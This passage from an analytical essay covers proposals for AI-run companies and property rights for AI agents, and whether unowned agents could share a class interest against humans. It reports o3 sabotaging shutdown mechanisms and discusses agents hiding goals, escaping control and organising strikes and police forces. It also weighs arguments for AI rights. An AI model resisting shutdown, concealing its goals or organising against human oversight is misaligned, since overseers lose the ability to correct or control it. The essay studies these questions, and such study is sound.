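New proposals would give such companies official status, though most still include a human in some role. Delaware, where more than a million businesses register, is considering an "artificial intelligence company" that would operate within a supervised trial scheme. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, an AI agent would run the company's daily affairs, and the company could own property, sue and be sued in its own name. In Fortune (2026), Delaware's secretary of state and John Nay, who heads the company Norm Ai, support the proposal, arguing that a legal identity would create a defined entity to hold responsible and claim damages from. Nay's company has an interest in the proposal.

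In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create a "non-human corporation," which AI agents or robots would run and which would not need human shareholders. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) explains that even the most autonomous version would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

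In a non-human corporation without shareholders, the law would separate liability from gain. The promoter could lose everything she owns if the company failed at the start, but she would have no right to its profits if it did well. She would presumably want a fee for taking that risk, which would be a human gain. But a promoter paid €5,000 would be no richer if the company later made €5 million, so she would have no stake in how it treated Ruth.

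The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that company law exists to provide a clearly accountable human, and that the bill removes that person. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, replied that a defined legal category would make such entities easier to regulate than software that operates out of sight. Both arguments concern who is accountable for the company, and neither settles who receives its profits.

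Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AIs run but humans always own. Every official act carries a digital certificate that ties it to the company. The owners are identifiable and may have to answer for harm that they could reasonably have prevented. The company also has money and computing power that a court can take away. Under what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis, an AI needs resources whatever its goals, so the threat of losing them gives it a reason to obey the law. This doesn't require the AIs to be conscious, only to act as if they were pursuing goals.

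People own A-corps, so the profits would in principle go to them. But Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers to look after the company's resources to further their own goals. Whatever a manager spends on those goals against its owner's wishes is an agency rent, so whether AI discrimination reduces to conflict between people depends on how well the owner can monitor the manager.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that almost any rights for AI, including machine-only corporations, would start a slide towards human disempowerment. They recommend that a natural person always control each AI system, that AI systems be registered, and that courts be able to read how the systems reached their decisions. A rule requiring human control would help make step 1 of the defender's argument true by law, if governments could enforce it.

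### The case for letting AIs own property

Matthew Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that some AIs should eventually have property and contract rights of their own, for the sake of human safety. He expects there to be agents whose goals people don't share but who are too weak to take over the world. If people can modify them or shut them down at will, such agents have a reason to hide their goals and try to escape. With legal rights, they could pursue the same goals openly. Barnett's example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it can own property, it does better by earning money and buying paperclips than by stealing, because theft could get it imprisoned or switched off and leave it with fewer paperclips.

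Barnett refers to an earlier paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, in which Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein use game theory to argue that humans and AIs with conflicting goals would by default face a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling the other. They argue that if AIs had the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, the two sides could make many small trades, and both would then have something to lose by fighting.

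A commenter on Barnett's essay compares his reasoning to giving burglars your money so they don't have to sneak around at night. The commenter argues that an AI will look for ways to break any law it would gain by breaking. Barnett answers that people also want different things and mostly live in peace, because institutions reward cooperation. He would not give AIs a right to steal or kill, and he concedes that his argument fails for an agent that wants to steal for its own sake. The commenter replies that people rarely look hard for profitable crimes because they badly want to fit in, and that AIs might lack this desire.

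Each side is partly right. Property gives the law some leverage over an agent, but only if the agent is likely enough to be caught. Suppose an agent owns €1,000 and could commit a crime that would double it, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught and losing everything. On average it would end up with €1,200, so an agent that cares only about the average would commit the crime. The chance of getting caught would have to exceed 50 percent to deter it. If the agent owned nothing, a fine couldn't deter it at all.

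If Barnett's proposal worked, it would also produce agents that, according to the reduction, don't exist, because an AI that owned what it earned would be bargaining for itself. Barnett suggests that an AI that shared people's goals could show it by donating its income to them. Humans would then receive the gains only because the AI chose to donate them, and it could presumably stop.

### Why selling to an agent doesn't make someone its principal

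A defender of the reduction can instead reply that even an agent that keeps its earnings must buy computing power from humans, so the money returns to people in the end.

Suppose an unowned agent sells 50 bicycles a month to unassisted people and charges each of them €20 more than it charges other agents. Together, the buyers lose €1,000 a month. The agent spends €600 of this on computing that costs the provider €500 to supply, and saves the other €400. By the same accounting as in the bargaining example, the human gain is the provider's €100 margin, a tenth of what the buyers lost.

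The provider isn't the agent's principal either. It doesn't tell the agent what to sell or to whom, and it would earn the same €100 if the agent made its money by treating everybody equally. A principal has a claim on whatever the agent gains. If the agent found a way to charge people another €20 without using more computing, a principal would gain €1,000 a month, but the provider would get nothing extra. Paying the provider doesn't mean the agent works for it, just as buying food with her wages doesn't mean Ruth works for the grocer.

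The defender has a better argument about the €400 in savings. Unspent money uses up no bicycles, food or electricity, so humans as a group still have everything they had before, although Ruth has less of it. An agent that saved forever would in effect be moving purchasing power from its customers to everyone else who holds money. But this argument holds only until the agent spends the money. Once it buys computing for its own projects, people can no longer use that computing.

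### From one agent's interest to a class interest

Unlike the shop's agent, an unowned agent with savings has its own stake in the bargain. Step 2 of the defender's argument therefore fails for this agent, because no principal receives what it gains. This doesn't refute step 4, since one agent's stake is not an interest that agents share as a class. For example, two unowned agents that sell bicycles in the same city compete, so each would be better off if the other disappeared.

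It can be hard to say how many agents there are. Arbel and colleagues distinguish between goals that are satisfied no matter who achieves them and goals that an agent must achieve itself. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, isn't satisfied when a friend does it. If a thousand copies want the same paperclips to exist and don't mind which copy makes them, they behave like one agent with one interest, but if each copy wants to make the paperclips itself, they are a thousand competing agents.

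Slight evidence suggests that some models distinguish between themselves and their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the instructions added that this was the only copy and would never run again. But the models may just have been responding to a dramatic sentence.

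Rival agents could still share a stake in a rule that applies to all of them, such as a law that takes away agents' savings. A right to own property would also help all of them, because one agent's right to keep its money doesn't reduce another's.

Every agent needs computing power, but so do hospitals and film studios, so AIs are not the only ones with an interest in cheaper computing. Agents also compete for it, and one that rents more machines raises the price for the rest. Permission to rent computing is a better candidate for an interest that unowned agents share and most people don't. If providers required a named human behind every account, all unowned agents would lose access, while most people would hardly notice the rule.

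Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes how agents with human-level abilities, and goals that conflict with people's, might begin to act on such a stake. They might start by going on strike at companies that employ AI workers, then pool money for research that benefits AIs generally. Later they could tax their members to fund a police force that protects them. Large AI corporations that consistently protected AI interests might serve the same purpose. Each step needs money that the agents can keep, so property rights would give them both a shared stake and the means to defend it. Goldstein nevertheless suggests bringing AIs into democratic institutions, because both people and AIs would usually do better with a bargain than with a war.

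Even then, the class would consist of unowned agents rather than AIs in general. The bicycle shop's agent, as a faithful delegate, has no savings to protect. Its owner might be glad if the government confiscated the wallet of an unowned competitor across the street. Omar, whose agent gets good prices from that competitor, might want it to stay in business. Each side of such a dispute would include humans and the AI agents that work for them. Owned agents would join the unowned ones only if they wanted something for themselves that their owners could take away, such as their earnings or the freedom to leave.
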